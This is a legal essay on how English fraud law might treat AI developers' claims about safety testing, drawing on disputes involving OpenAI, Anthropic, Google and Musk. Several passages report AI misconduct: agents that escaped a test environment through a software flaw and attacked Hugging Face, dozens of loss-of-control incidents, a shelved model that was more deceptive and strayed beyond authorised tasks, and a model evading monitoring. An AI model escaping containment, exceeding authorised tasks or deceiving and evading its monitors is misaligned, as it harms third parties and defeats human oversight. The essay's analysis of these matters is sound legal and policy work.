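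OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI described it as the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards", but said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said one set of safeguards appeared to be missing. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, these were protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

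OpenAI answered that its framework did not require the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It read the framework as requiring them only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work unsupervised for long periods, and it believed that the model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy campaign group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

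The Midas Project also doubted the finding about autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

A fraud lawyer would ask what OpenAI's staff meant by "activating the associated safeguards" and how they expected people to read it, much as the Court of Appeal did with the car hire form in *Adams*. The phrase would have been a half-truth if staff had realised that readers would take it to cover every safeguard in the framework and had left out the exception. But OpenAI explained its reading in the same card, so anyone who read the whole card would have known which reading it had adopted. Critics could still argue that a company should not interpret its own rule when the rule becomes inconvenient,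 but that complaint is about how OpenAI keeps its promises rather than whether it misled readers.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The question came up again in July, when experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for models it was using internally on a large scale.

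In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, which should be easier to settle. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control" (people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system), and had not published them for its Astra models (reported by Forlini, 2026, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI has published a good deal about GPT-6 Astra's safety, including an overview of its tests and of stricter isolation for models in development. It remains unclear whether any of this material amounts to the promised assessment. Anyone can compare the commitment with what OpenAI has published, which is not possible for most allegations about a developer's internal tests.

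### Assurances about secure testing

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an incident that July. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By the state's account, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In an August letter to OpenAI, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, a group of state attorneys general said the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was either secure or isolated. An agent had exploited a software flaw to reach the internet.

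The November claim also covers what OpenAI had told people. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The office alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, and that OpenAI had not followed its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

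OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). In its account of the Astra models, OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. Those repairs are weak evidence that its earlier assurances were false. A company can sincerely believe a test environment is secure, discover that it isn't and then fix it.

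In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them would matter under the Fraud Act. Staff who missed the signs would not have known that an assurance about containment might be untrue, but if they saw the signs and repeated the assurance anyway, a prosecutor would have the beginnings of a case. California does not have to choose between the two, because it is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that do not require proof of dishonesty in the English sense.

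The dates would also matter, because an assurance OpenAI gave before the first escape would be hard to attack, while one it gave after the fortieth would need explaining. The introduction to the complaint summarises the assurances without quoting or dating them, and an English prosecutor would need those details first. The records that might settle the matter are also in dispute. In late September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a formal demand for information (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state now says that OpenAI responded with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

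In early December, about three weeks after the lawsuit was filed, no court had ruled on these claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, a civil wrong similar to deceit (PPC Land, 2026). The state alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI responded that it had put safety measures in place (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

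A general assurance that a chatbot is safe would be as vague as "safe to deploy". The allegation about suppressed warnings is much more specific. If Florida can produce a warning and show who read it and what the company told customers afterwards, it will have evidence about what the company knew, which the Pieces and Google disputes lacked. The warnings will prove far less if they turn out to be ordinary disagreements among staff.

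### Musk v Altman

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, complaining that it had abandoned its original non-profit structure by becoming a commercial business. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. It never decided whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises, although people sometimes cite the case as a test of that question. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

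The judge agreed and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). The result does not establish whether OpenAI broke a promise.

The case has little to do with safety testing. A promise to run a company for the public benefit may well reassure people who worry about dangerous AI, but it does not describe a test or a model. As with Google's promises in Seoul, a fraud charge would require proof that the people who made the promise never meant to keep it. England has no general time limit for prosecuting serious fraud, so a late complaint would not end a criminal case in the same way, although old evidence of intent is often poor.

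### Weak evidence and withheld examples

A safety report can contain nothing false and still do little to persuade an expert. The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more than once. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had given the reviewers unpublished material. In a later note, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

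METR's October 2026 review covered a newer report on a different risk, that Anthropic's models might act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of their safeguards or alignment training. It considered the report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. It also said that some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

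METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but tentatively agreed with its conclusion. "The risk is low" is an opinion, and it would be a false representation if the people at Anthropic responsible for it did not believe it. METR did not suggest that they disbelieved it. An opinion can also imply that the speaker has reasonable grounds for it, as the hotel seller's opinion did in *Smith*. But a long report sets out its grounds for readers to inspect, so they have less reason to assume that the company has better ones it has not mentioned. A one-line summary for customers, such as "independent experts confirm our risk is low", would be much more open to challenge, because it would give METR's conclusion without METR's reasons.

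The withheld examples raise a harder issue, because adding them back would have changed at least one expert reader's view of the monitoring. Omitting them would make the public version a half-truth only if it gave a better impression of the monitoring than the examples justified, and fraud would require that the people who wrote it knew it might. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such details, since a description of how a model evaded monitoring could help someone else do the same. Unlike the developer in the invented case, who told nobody about the twelfth result, Anthropic also let METR draw on the withheld material, and METR was free to publish its unfavourable reaction.

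An example of a false statement would be a claim that Anthropic monitored every agent, made by someone who knew of an exception. Anthropic's report instead discusses such an exception. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi, lists a section on an instance in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The incident might count against Anthropic's safety practices, but because Anthropic disclosed it, a charge of concealing it would be difficult to support.

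### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes act on bad test results. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

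A developer that withholds a model does not have to tell customers that the model is safe, so it has little occasion to make a misleading statement about it. OpenAI's decision to withhold a model is not evidence of whether its statements about its other models were accurate. But it could be evidence in a later case of what "safe enough to release" means inside the company. If staff had treated an alignment result as a reason to withhold one model, they would find it harder to claim that they thought a similar result on another model was irrelevant.

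Another developer might honestly weigh the same evidence differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The companies were judging different models and different safeguards, so OpenAI's caution does not prove that Anthropic's confidence was false. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors had reason to pay attention to what they said.

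### Facts, promises and judgements

These disputes rarely fit into one category. Several involve both a factual question that could be checked against records and a judgement that cannot.

| Dispute | Main type | What would help to settle it | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces: hallucination rate | Checkable fact, once the terms are clear | The error counts and the method of calculation | Settlement in 2024, with no admission |
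| Google: Seoul commitments | Promise | Evidence of what Google intended in May 2024 | None; the promises were voluntary |
| Google: outside testing of Gemini 2.5 | Checkable fact | The dates of the tests, some of which Google has disclosed | None |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Promise with disputed wording, plus a judgement about autonomy | How staff read the framework before the launch | Attorney general would not comment in February 2026 |
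| OpenAI: loss-of-control assessments | Promise that outsiders can check | The commitment and the published documents | None reported in September 2026 |
| California v OpenAI | Fact (monitoring and isolation) | The exact assurances, their dates and the incident logs | Lawsuit filed in November 2026 |
| Florida v OpenAI and Altman | Judgement about safety, plus an alleged fact about suppressed warnings | Internal warnings and later statements to customers | Lawsuit filed in June 2026 |
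| Musk v Altman | Promise about the company's structure and purpose | Evidence of the founders' intentions | Dismissed as too late in May 2026 |
| METR on Anthropic's risk reports | Judgement | Better evidence about the models and their monitoring | None; METR is not a regulator |

Promises appear often in this record, but on their own they are a weak basis for a fraud charge, because companies change their plans for many honest reasons. A developer is more exposed if it breaks a promise while still telling customers that it is keeping it. Unlike "we will test every model before release", the statement "we test every model before release" describes current practice, and a single untested model can make it false. California's allegation that OpenAI gave assurances about its safeguards while departing from its own policies comes closest to this pattern. To prove it, the state would have to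 compare each assurance with what was happening inside the company on the day OpenAI gave it.

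## When silence about test results breaches a legal duty

Suppose the developer in the £40 million case had never written to the bank about its testing. The bank asked about price and speed and signed without mentioning safety. The developer's staff knew that the version they were selling had failed the twelfth evaluation, but kept quiet because they wanted the deal. A prosecutor would have no statement to call false or misleading. The charge would have to be fraud by failing to disclose information under section 3, and it could succeed only if the developer had a legal duty to tell the bank about the failed evaluation.

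### Where a legal duty comes from

The Act does not define "legal duty". The Home Office's notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* borrow the Law Commission's explanation, which gives five possible sources:

- a statute, such as the rules on company prospectuses;
- a transaction of "utmost good faith", in which one side must volunteer what the other needs to know, such as a contract of insurance;
- the express or implied terms of a contract, whether written or oral;
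- the custom of a particular trade or market; and
- a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must put another's interests before their own, as an agent must for a principal.

The Law Commission added that a duty exists if the victim could sue for damages over the silence or set aside an agreement made because of it. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully said in January that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill and lost most of his patients. By the time the parties signed in May, the practice was almost worthless, but he had not mentioned the change, and the Court of Appeal allowed the sale to be undone. An AI developer that truthfully reported a clean record in March, then hid an April failure from a buyer who signed in May, would be in much the same position. A prosecutor could charge the developer under section 3, as an alternative to arguing,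 as in *DPP v Ray*, that it was still making the March statement in May.

Section 3 does not cover moral duties to disclose, because Parliament did not adopt the Law Commission's proposal to go beyond legal duties. The Commission gave the example of an antique dealer who calls on vulnerable people and buys their heirlooms for far less than they are worth, without lying about their value. He commits no offence under section 3 unless he has a legal duty to speak.

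According to the CPS's guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*, the judge decides whether the alleged facts are capable of creating a legal duty to disclose, and the jury decides whether the relationship that would create it existed. If nobody disputes the point, the judge may tell the jury that there was a duty. The charge must identify the duty, the relationship behind it and the information withheld.

Section 3 therefore works differently from section 2 when a document is ambiguous. In *Adams*, the case about the car hire form, the jury had to consider what the defendant thought the question meant. Under section 3, the judge would have to decide whether a clause requiring a developer to report "safety failures" covers the twelfth evaluation. What the developer's staff thought the clause meant would matter only to whether they were dishonest.

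### A duty found and a duty missing

In *R v Razoq (Adil)* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, the duty to disclose came from contract. Razoq, a doctor, took locum work through agencies without telling them about disciplinary action against him, which his contracts with them required him to disclose. An AI supplier that agrees to report bad test results and then hides one is in a similar position.

A breach of contract does not by itself prove dishonesty. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2014) describes a professional discipline case about another doctor, who had not told an NHS trust about a warning from the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator. The court was prepared to accept that he might have had a contractual duty to tell the trust, but remarked that "not every breach of duty is dishonest". It found that he had not been dishonest, because the GMC's letter had indicated that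 the GMC would inform his employers itself.

*R v D* (2019), a council tax case, is the one that should worry a prosecutor most. Local Government Lawyer reports that a woman told Hertsmere Borough Council she had moved out of a property. The council believed that she still lived there, possibly with a tenant, and was misusing the discount for people who live alone. It prosecuted her on several counts, including one under section 3 for failing to disclose that she lived at the address.

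The council said it was obvious that residents must tell their local authority where they live, and ludicrous to suggest otherwise. The Crown Court judge was inclined to agree and gave the prosecution extra time to find a rule requiring this. It could not find one, so he ruled that there was no duty. The Court of Appeal saw "no real answer" to his reasoning. The woman might well owe the tax, and the council could recover it, but that did not mean she had to notify anyone. Red Lion Chambers' *Fraud Newsletter 31* (2019) draws the same distinction between a liability to pay and a liability to notify.

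The appeal judges also refused to read a duty into the legislation. Hertsmere council had struggled to say what the added words would be, and the duty would have applied to an enormous number of people. The judges asked whether the council had a large department to handle all the notifications it claimed to be owed, and got the impression that it did not.

A prosecutor who told a jury that an AI company obviously has to disclose a failed safety test would risk the same result. Lawyers would still have to identify a legal rule that requires disclosure, even if most people probably think the company should disclose. A "failed safety test" is also harder to define than an address.

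### Small omissions and ignorance of the duty

Once a duty exists, the CPS reads section 3 very broadly. It says in its guidance that the missing information need not be "material" or "relevant", and that there is no minimum amount. A person who disclosed 90 per cent of what the law required and left out an unimportant 10 per cent could meet every element of the offence except dishonesty. But the CPS calls such prosecutions "unusual" and tells its lawyers to consider the relative standing of the parties and any explanation the defendant gives.

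That is a fair reading, because the section contains no word like "material". In practice, most duties to disclose have their own threshold. A prospectus must contain what is material to investors, and a business seeking insurance must disclose material circumstances. The CPS's view would matter most under a loosely drafted contract. A developer that promised a customer "all safety test results" might break the promise every day, because its engineers constantly run small tests while training a model. Nobody would call it dishonest to leave out most of those results.

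The CPS also says that ignorance of the duty is no defence, and that inadvertence or incompetence is not a defence in itself. It describes the offence as one of "strict liability" in that respect. The Law Commission had wanted a narrower offence, under which a defendant would at least have to know of the circumstances that gave rise to the duty, or be aware that they might exist. The Act contains no such requirement, so its wording supports the CPS's view.

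But the offence requires both dishonesty and an intention to gain or cause loss *by* the failure to disclose, so "strict liability" is a misleading label. An engineer who forgot to attach a file did not intend to gain anything by forgetting. A sales director who believed that a colleague had already sent the bank the twelfth result would also have a good defence, because the jury must judge her on the facts as she believed them. The rule would matter for a director who knew that the bank had not seen the result, wrongly assumed that the contract let her withhold it, and withheld it to save the deal. Her mistake about the contract would help her only if the jury concluded from it that she had not been dishonest.

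David Ormerod's criticism that the Act is undefined, which Oxford University Press summarises for students, seems fairer for silence than for outright lies. Everyone knows that lying to a customer is wrong, but a duty to speak can depend on a clause the defendant has never read. Child and Ormerod (2021), in *Chapter 10 Summary*, classify the fraud offences as inchoate, meaning they require no actual harm, and section 3 does not require the defendant to say anything. Requiring a definite rule, as *R v D* does, therefore gives defendants protection that the dishonesty test alone does not.

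### What a developer owes its customers

For a business customer such as a bank, the contract is by far the most likely source of a duty. A clause might require the supplier to tell the bank within five days if the model fails a safety evaluation. The supplier would then owe the bank a duty to disclose whatever the clause described, and that duty would almost certainly count under section 3. An intention to gain does not require a new sale because, as the CPS points out, a gain includes keeping what one already has. Staff who hid a failure so that the bank would not terminate the contract would intend that kind of gain.

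A developer that warrants that "the supplier has disclosed all failed safety evaluations" is making a statement about the past. If the statement is false, section 2 is the natural charge, and the prosecution need not prove a duty to disclose. A cautious customer would want both a warranty about past tests and a promise to report later ones.

Courts imply unwritten terms into a contract only if it would not work without them or they are too obvious to need stating. In 2019 the High Court held that the Post Office owed its sub-postmasters an implied duty of good faith, because their contracts were long-term and depended on trust. A developer that spent years building a system inside a hospital might owe a similar duty. An ordinary subscription to a model would probably not create one. After *R v D*, a criminal court would be wary of implying a duty.

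Procurement questions alone do not usually create a duty to disclose. If a bank asks whether a model has failed any safety test, the developer may decline to answer. A partial answer that misleads is a half-truth and falls under section 2. A duty might arise if the developer had accepted tender rules that required complete answers, since those rules could form a contract. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies such as hospital trusts can exclude a supplier that gives incomplete or misleading information, but that power does not itself create a duty on the supplier to volunteer information.

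The Law Commission's list of other sources of a duty to disclose is of little help to the bank, because a developer selling to it at arm's length is not its fiduciary, and a sale of software is not a contract of utmost good faith.

### Investors, insurers and consumers

A company that lists its shares on the main London market normally has to publish a prospectus containing the information material to an investor's assessment of its finances and prospects. This duty benefits investors, and it would count as a legal duty to disclose under the Fraud Act, since the Law Commission gives prospectuses as an example. It would not cover every failed evaluation. A bad score on one test of a minor model might not matter to shareholders, but a failure that could delay the company's main product by six months very likely would.

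After listing, the company must promptly publish inside information, meaning precise, unpublished facts that would be likely to significantly affect the share price. It may delay if immediate publication would harm its legitimate interests, as long as the delay is not likely to mislead the public and the company can keep the information confidential. A developer still investigating a failed test might be entitled to wait. Investors in a private funding round have no prospectus and depend mostly on what they negotiated.

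Insurance gives prosecutors some of their strongest arguments for a legal duty to disclose, though one standard example is out of date. The Home Office's notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* describe a person who intentionally fails to disclose a heart condition when applying for life insurance. In 2012 Parliament changed the law for consumers, who must now take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything but no longer have to volunteer information. Today, someone who gave a false answer about their heart would be a better fit for section 2.

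Businesses still have to volunteer information to their insurers. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2014) dealt with this duty separately, and the Insurance Act 2015 followed. A business must now make a "fair presentation" of the risk, which means disclosing every material circumstance that its senior managers know or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask more. If the breach is deliberate or reckless, the insurer can treat the policy as though it had never existed. That remedy meets the Law Commission's test for a legal duty.

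A developer seeking insurance against customer claims would probably have to tell its insurer that the version on sale had failed its only safety evaluation. If its managers hid the result to get a lower premium, they could be guilty of fraud against the insurer, even though they had no duty to disclose it to the bank.

Consumer law also forbids traders to omit information that the average consumer needs, but it is doubtful whether this amounts to a legal duty to disclose under section 3. The ban is statutory, which suggests that it does. However, the private right to redress for unfair practices that Parliament gave consumers in 2014 covered misleading actions and aggressive selling but not omissions, so a consumer may have no claim based on the omission alone. Prosecutors have little reason to test the point, because the consumer offence does not require proof of dishonesty. In any case,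 the rules protect consumers, so they would not help a bank.

### Voluntary promises and trade custom

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google and others signed in Seoul come closest to a general promise to be open about safety testing, but the signatories made them to governments and the public, not to particular customers. Because the commitments are voluntary, they give nobody a right to damages or to undo a contract, so breaking them would almost certainly not satisfy section 3.

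Publishing test results is probably not yet a binding custom of the AI trade, though a prosecutor might argue that it is. Most leading developers now issue a system card with a major model, and a bank might reasonably expect one. But English law treats a common practice as a binding custom only if it is certain, reasonable, well known in the trade and regarded there as an obligation. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lack of any safety report for GPT-4.1 suggest that developers do not yet see publication as an obligation. They also choose which tests to report. Publication could become a custom if customers began to insist on system cards and developers stopped treating them as optional.

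The memoranda of understanding that the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding, so they would not create a duty to disclose. A separate contract that gave the UK AI Security Institute access to a model might do so if it required the developer to identify the version supplied or hand over earlier results. The developer would owe that duty to the government, not to its customers. A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer hid the information to gain money or property, for example because it planned to use the institute's good opinion to win a contract.

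As of December 2026, no UK statute in force appears to require frontier developers to publish or report their safety tests. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. If Parliament passed such rules, section 3 would not need amending to cover them, but how it applied would depend largely on whether developers had to report to customers, to the public or only to a regulator.

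### AI disclosure laws abroad

The EU, California and New York have all gone further. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's safety rules start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can meet them by following the code of practice or by showing that it complies another way. New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes the amended Act.

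| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | The European AI Office, and businesses that build the model into their own systems | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and state officials |
| Main information about testing | A risk report before release; documents on the model's abilities and limits | A transparency report with each new frontier model; regular summaries of risks from internal use | A transparency report by the time of deployment, which can be a system card; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months |
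| Deadline for serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
| False statements | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | A ban on materially false or misleading statements about certain matters | A ban on materially false or misleading reports |

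Incident reporting would seldom reveal a failed evaluation. Reportable incidents under SB 53 include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. Kodama and Chen note that the second category excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. A bad result is more likely to belong in a transparency report, where SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

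SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer must satisfy both halves of that exception, so one that sincerely but unreasonably believed its model was safe could still face a penalty. Under the Fraud Act, a sincere belief that the statement was true would be a defence, even if the belief was foolish. SB 53 also does not require proof that anyone intended to gain. But it is much narrower in another respect, because it defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A developer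 that hid a model's tendency to give bank customers bad advice would not be covered.

One of the EU duties is closer to what an English prosecutor would want, because it is owed to current or prospective customers. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give businesses that intend to build it into their own AI systems enough information to understand its abilities and limitations. A bank in Frankfurt building an advice service on the model could say that the developer owed it information directly. It is less clear how much detail the developer must give about individual tests, and a bank using the model only in London might not be covered.

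### Foreign duties and duties to regulators

Section 3, headed *Fraud by failing to disclose information*, refers to information that a person "is under a legal duty to disclose". It does not specify which country's law must impose the duty, and no reported English decision appears to settle whether a duty under foreign law is enough.

Contracts are the easier case. An English bank might buy a model from a Californian company under a contract governed by New York law. English courts regularly enforce duties under such contracts, and it would be odd if the supplier could avoid the risk of a charge for hiding a failed test by choosing New York law instead of English law. Expert witnesses would explain the foreign law, and the judge would decide what it required.

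It is less clear whether a duty under foreign regulation counts. The defence could argue that a "legal duty" in a criminal statute means one recognised by domestic law, and that a London jury should not have to punish breaches of Californian public policy. The prosecution would reply that a duty under foreign legislation is still a legal duty, and that the silence is criminal because of the dishonesty and intended gain. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a prosecutor would be unwise to rest a case on California's SB 53 alone.

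Section 3 could cover a failure to disclose information to a regulator, because it applies to disclosure to "another person", and in law a public body can be a person. In *R v D*, the judges looked in the council tax legislation for a duty on residents to notify the council and found none. If they had found one, the case could presumably have continued. The regulator need not lose anything, because the defendant need only intend to make a gain. A developer that hid a failed test from a regulator so that it could keep selling its model would intend to gain from its customers.

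However, such a charge would be about deceiving the regulator. A developer that told the European AI Office about the twelfth evaluation but said nothing to the bank would have done its duty to the office. Section 3, read very literally, might cover a person who owes information to one body and fails to give it to someone else. But the CPS tells prosecutors to identify the precise relationship that gave rise to the duty, which makes sense only if the duty is owed to the person left uninformed. Laws that require publication, such as SB 53, reduce this problem because a bank is part of the public for whom the report is written.

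Foreign reports may be more useful to an English prosecutor as evidence under section 2. Pao and colleagues describe an American case about Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, though it had to tell regulators what had happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 the court compared the public account with the regulatory record and found the gap large enough to let important claims proceed. It had not yet decided whether anyone was liable. Similarly, a frank report to Californian officials about a failed test could help show that a developer knew its reassuring letter to a London bank was misleading.

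### The twelfth evaluation

If the developer said nothing to the bank, a prosecution under section 3 for failing to disclose the result would probably fail. The two companies were at arm's length, and until they signed, no contract imposed a duty to disclose. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the general practice of publishing system cards would create a legal duty. If SB 53 applied to the developer and the twelfth evaluation was part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, the prosecution could argue that the developer was legally required to publish the result, but it would first have to establish that section 3 covers duties under foreign law.

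The bank's position would improve if it signed a contract that required the developer to report failed evaluations. If the clause covered any failure "known to the supplier during the term", the developer would have to disclose the twelfth result on the first day, even though it dated from before the contract. Staff who withheld it so that the bank would keep paying could be guilty under section 3. If the clause covered only evaluations "carried out during the term", staff could lawfully say nothing about the twelfth result unless leaving it out made something they had already said misleading.

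In the original version of the case, the developer told the bank that it had tested "this model" thoroughly and found it safe. Section 2 is therefore the better charge, and the prosecution would not need to establish a legal duty to disclose. Section 3 might still be a useful alternative if the defence persuaded the jury that the developer's statement meant very little.

Companies often sign a confidentiality or trial agreement before they negotiate the main contract. If a bank used that agreement to require disclosure of every failed safety evaluation of the version on offer, it would have a contractual right to the twelfth result before committing to pay £40 million.

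## Proving knowledge, dishonesty and intent to gain

The jury may accept that the developer's sentence to the bank falsely implied that the developer knew of no failed safety evaluation of the model it was selling. To secure a conviction, the prosecution must still prove that the person who made the statement had the required knowledge, was dishonest and intended to make a gain or cause a loss.

A charge of fraud has to allege all of this. In *R v Vikas Sharma*, published on the National Archives' website, the defendant faced eight counts under the Act. Each count concerned something he had allegedly told a named investor, and alleged a false representation "which he knew was or might be untrue or misleading". A count in the invented case would name one of the developer's employees and the bank, then set out the meaning that the prosecution says was false.

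### What the speaker knew

The test of knowledge under section 2 of the Act is subjective. It depends on what the defendant actually knew, whereas an objective test would depend on what a reasonable person in his position would have known. In *R v Augunas* (2013), the Court of Appeal quashed a man's fraud convictions because the trial judge had left it unclear which test applied, according to *R v Darius Augunas* (2013), a summary from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association. *Fraud by false representation*, a criminal defence barrister's guide, explains that it does not matter what the speaker ought to have known. An account manager does not commit fraud merely by carelessly failing to read the test results before writing to the bank.

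The statement must also be untrue or misleading in fact. Suppose a sales director tells the bank that the model passed its latest evaluation. He believes it failed, but engineers reran the test that morning and the model passed. Because his statement was true, he is not guilty of fraud under section 2, though he might be guilty of attempting it.

The CPS guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*, states that the defendant must actually know that the representation might be untrue, and that "awareness of a risk that it might be untrue" is not enough. This distinction is puzzling, because someone who knows that a statement might be untrue is surely aware of a risk that it is. The Law Commission does not seem to have had it in mind, since it expected people who took a small and reasonable risk of being wrong to escape conviction because they were not dishonest, rather than because they lacked knowledge.

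The CPS's distinction makes more sense if it is between having a reason to doubt a particular statement and knowing that people generally make mistakes. The CPS does not say this, but this reading would suit an industry where every test is uncertain.

A person cannot avoid liability by arranging not to find out the truth. In *Regina v Griffiths* (1974), the Court of Appeal held that a jury may find that a defendant knew or believed goods were stolen because he deliberately closed his eyes to the circumstances. The same argument should be easier to make under section 2, where the defendant need only know that a statement *might* be misleading. Suppose the account manager hears that the twelfth result has arrived and asks a colleague not to tell him what it is until the bank has signed. He does not know that the model failed, but he knows that there is a result and that it may be bad, and he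 is about to write as if it were good.

The civil law of deceit covers people who do not care whether what they say is true. *Chapter EM5106*, a manual passage on the legal database vLex, traces this to the House of Lords decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889) and explains that someone who is indifferent to the truth of a statement does not honestly believe it. A salesperson who ticks "yes" beside every safety question without checking is indifferent in this sense. Section 2 probably covers him too, since he knows that some of the answers might be wrong.

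The manual also explains that a speaker is not fraudulent in civil law if he believed his statement was true as he understood it, as long as the words could reasonably have that meaning. As *Hayes and Palombo* confirmed, his own understanding can also protect him in a criminal trial, unless he noticed that the bank might read the words differently.

### "Might be" when every test is uncertain

An honest evaluator knows that any claim about a model's safety might turn out to be wrong. If this general doubt were enough, every safety claim would meet the knowledge requirement, and only dishonesty and intent would separate honest developers from criminals.

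A failed test gives her a different kind of doubt, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that after the eleven passes she put the chance that the release version was unsafe at 5 per cent. Suppose also that the twelfth evaluation would fail an unsafe model 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the model is unsafe once it has failed is

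(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

The failure has raised her estimate from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. These figures are invented, and a jury would not need to calculate them. But the increase came from one identifiable fact. She knew it and the bank did not, which is probably a better guide than any percentage to whether she knew the statement might be misleading.

Knowledge is much easier to prove if the charge is about the tests rather than the model, because a person who ran an evaluation can be quite certain that it produced a failing score.

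### How the test of dishonesty changed

The jury considers dishonesty only if it finds that the defendant knowingly made a misleading statement. There will then often be little left to argue about, but the defendant may still say that his conduct was not dishonest.

For 35 years juries considered that defence under *R v Ghosh* (1982). Ghosh was a locum surgeon who claimed fees for operations that he had not performed, or that the NHS had provided without a fee. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction and used the case to clarify a confused area of law. A jury first had to decide whether the defendant's conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary honest people. If it was, the jury then had to decide whether he must have realised that such people would consider it dishonest. The court feared that, without the second requirement, a jury might convict a visitor from a country with free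 public transport who got off a London bus without paying.

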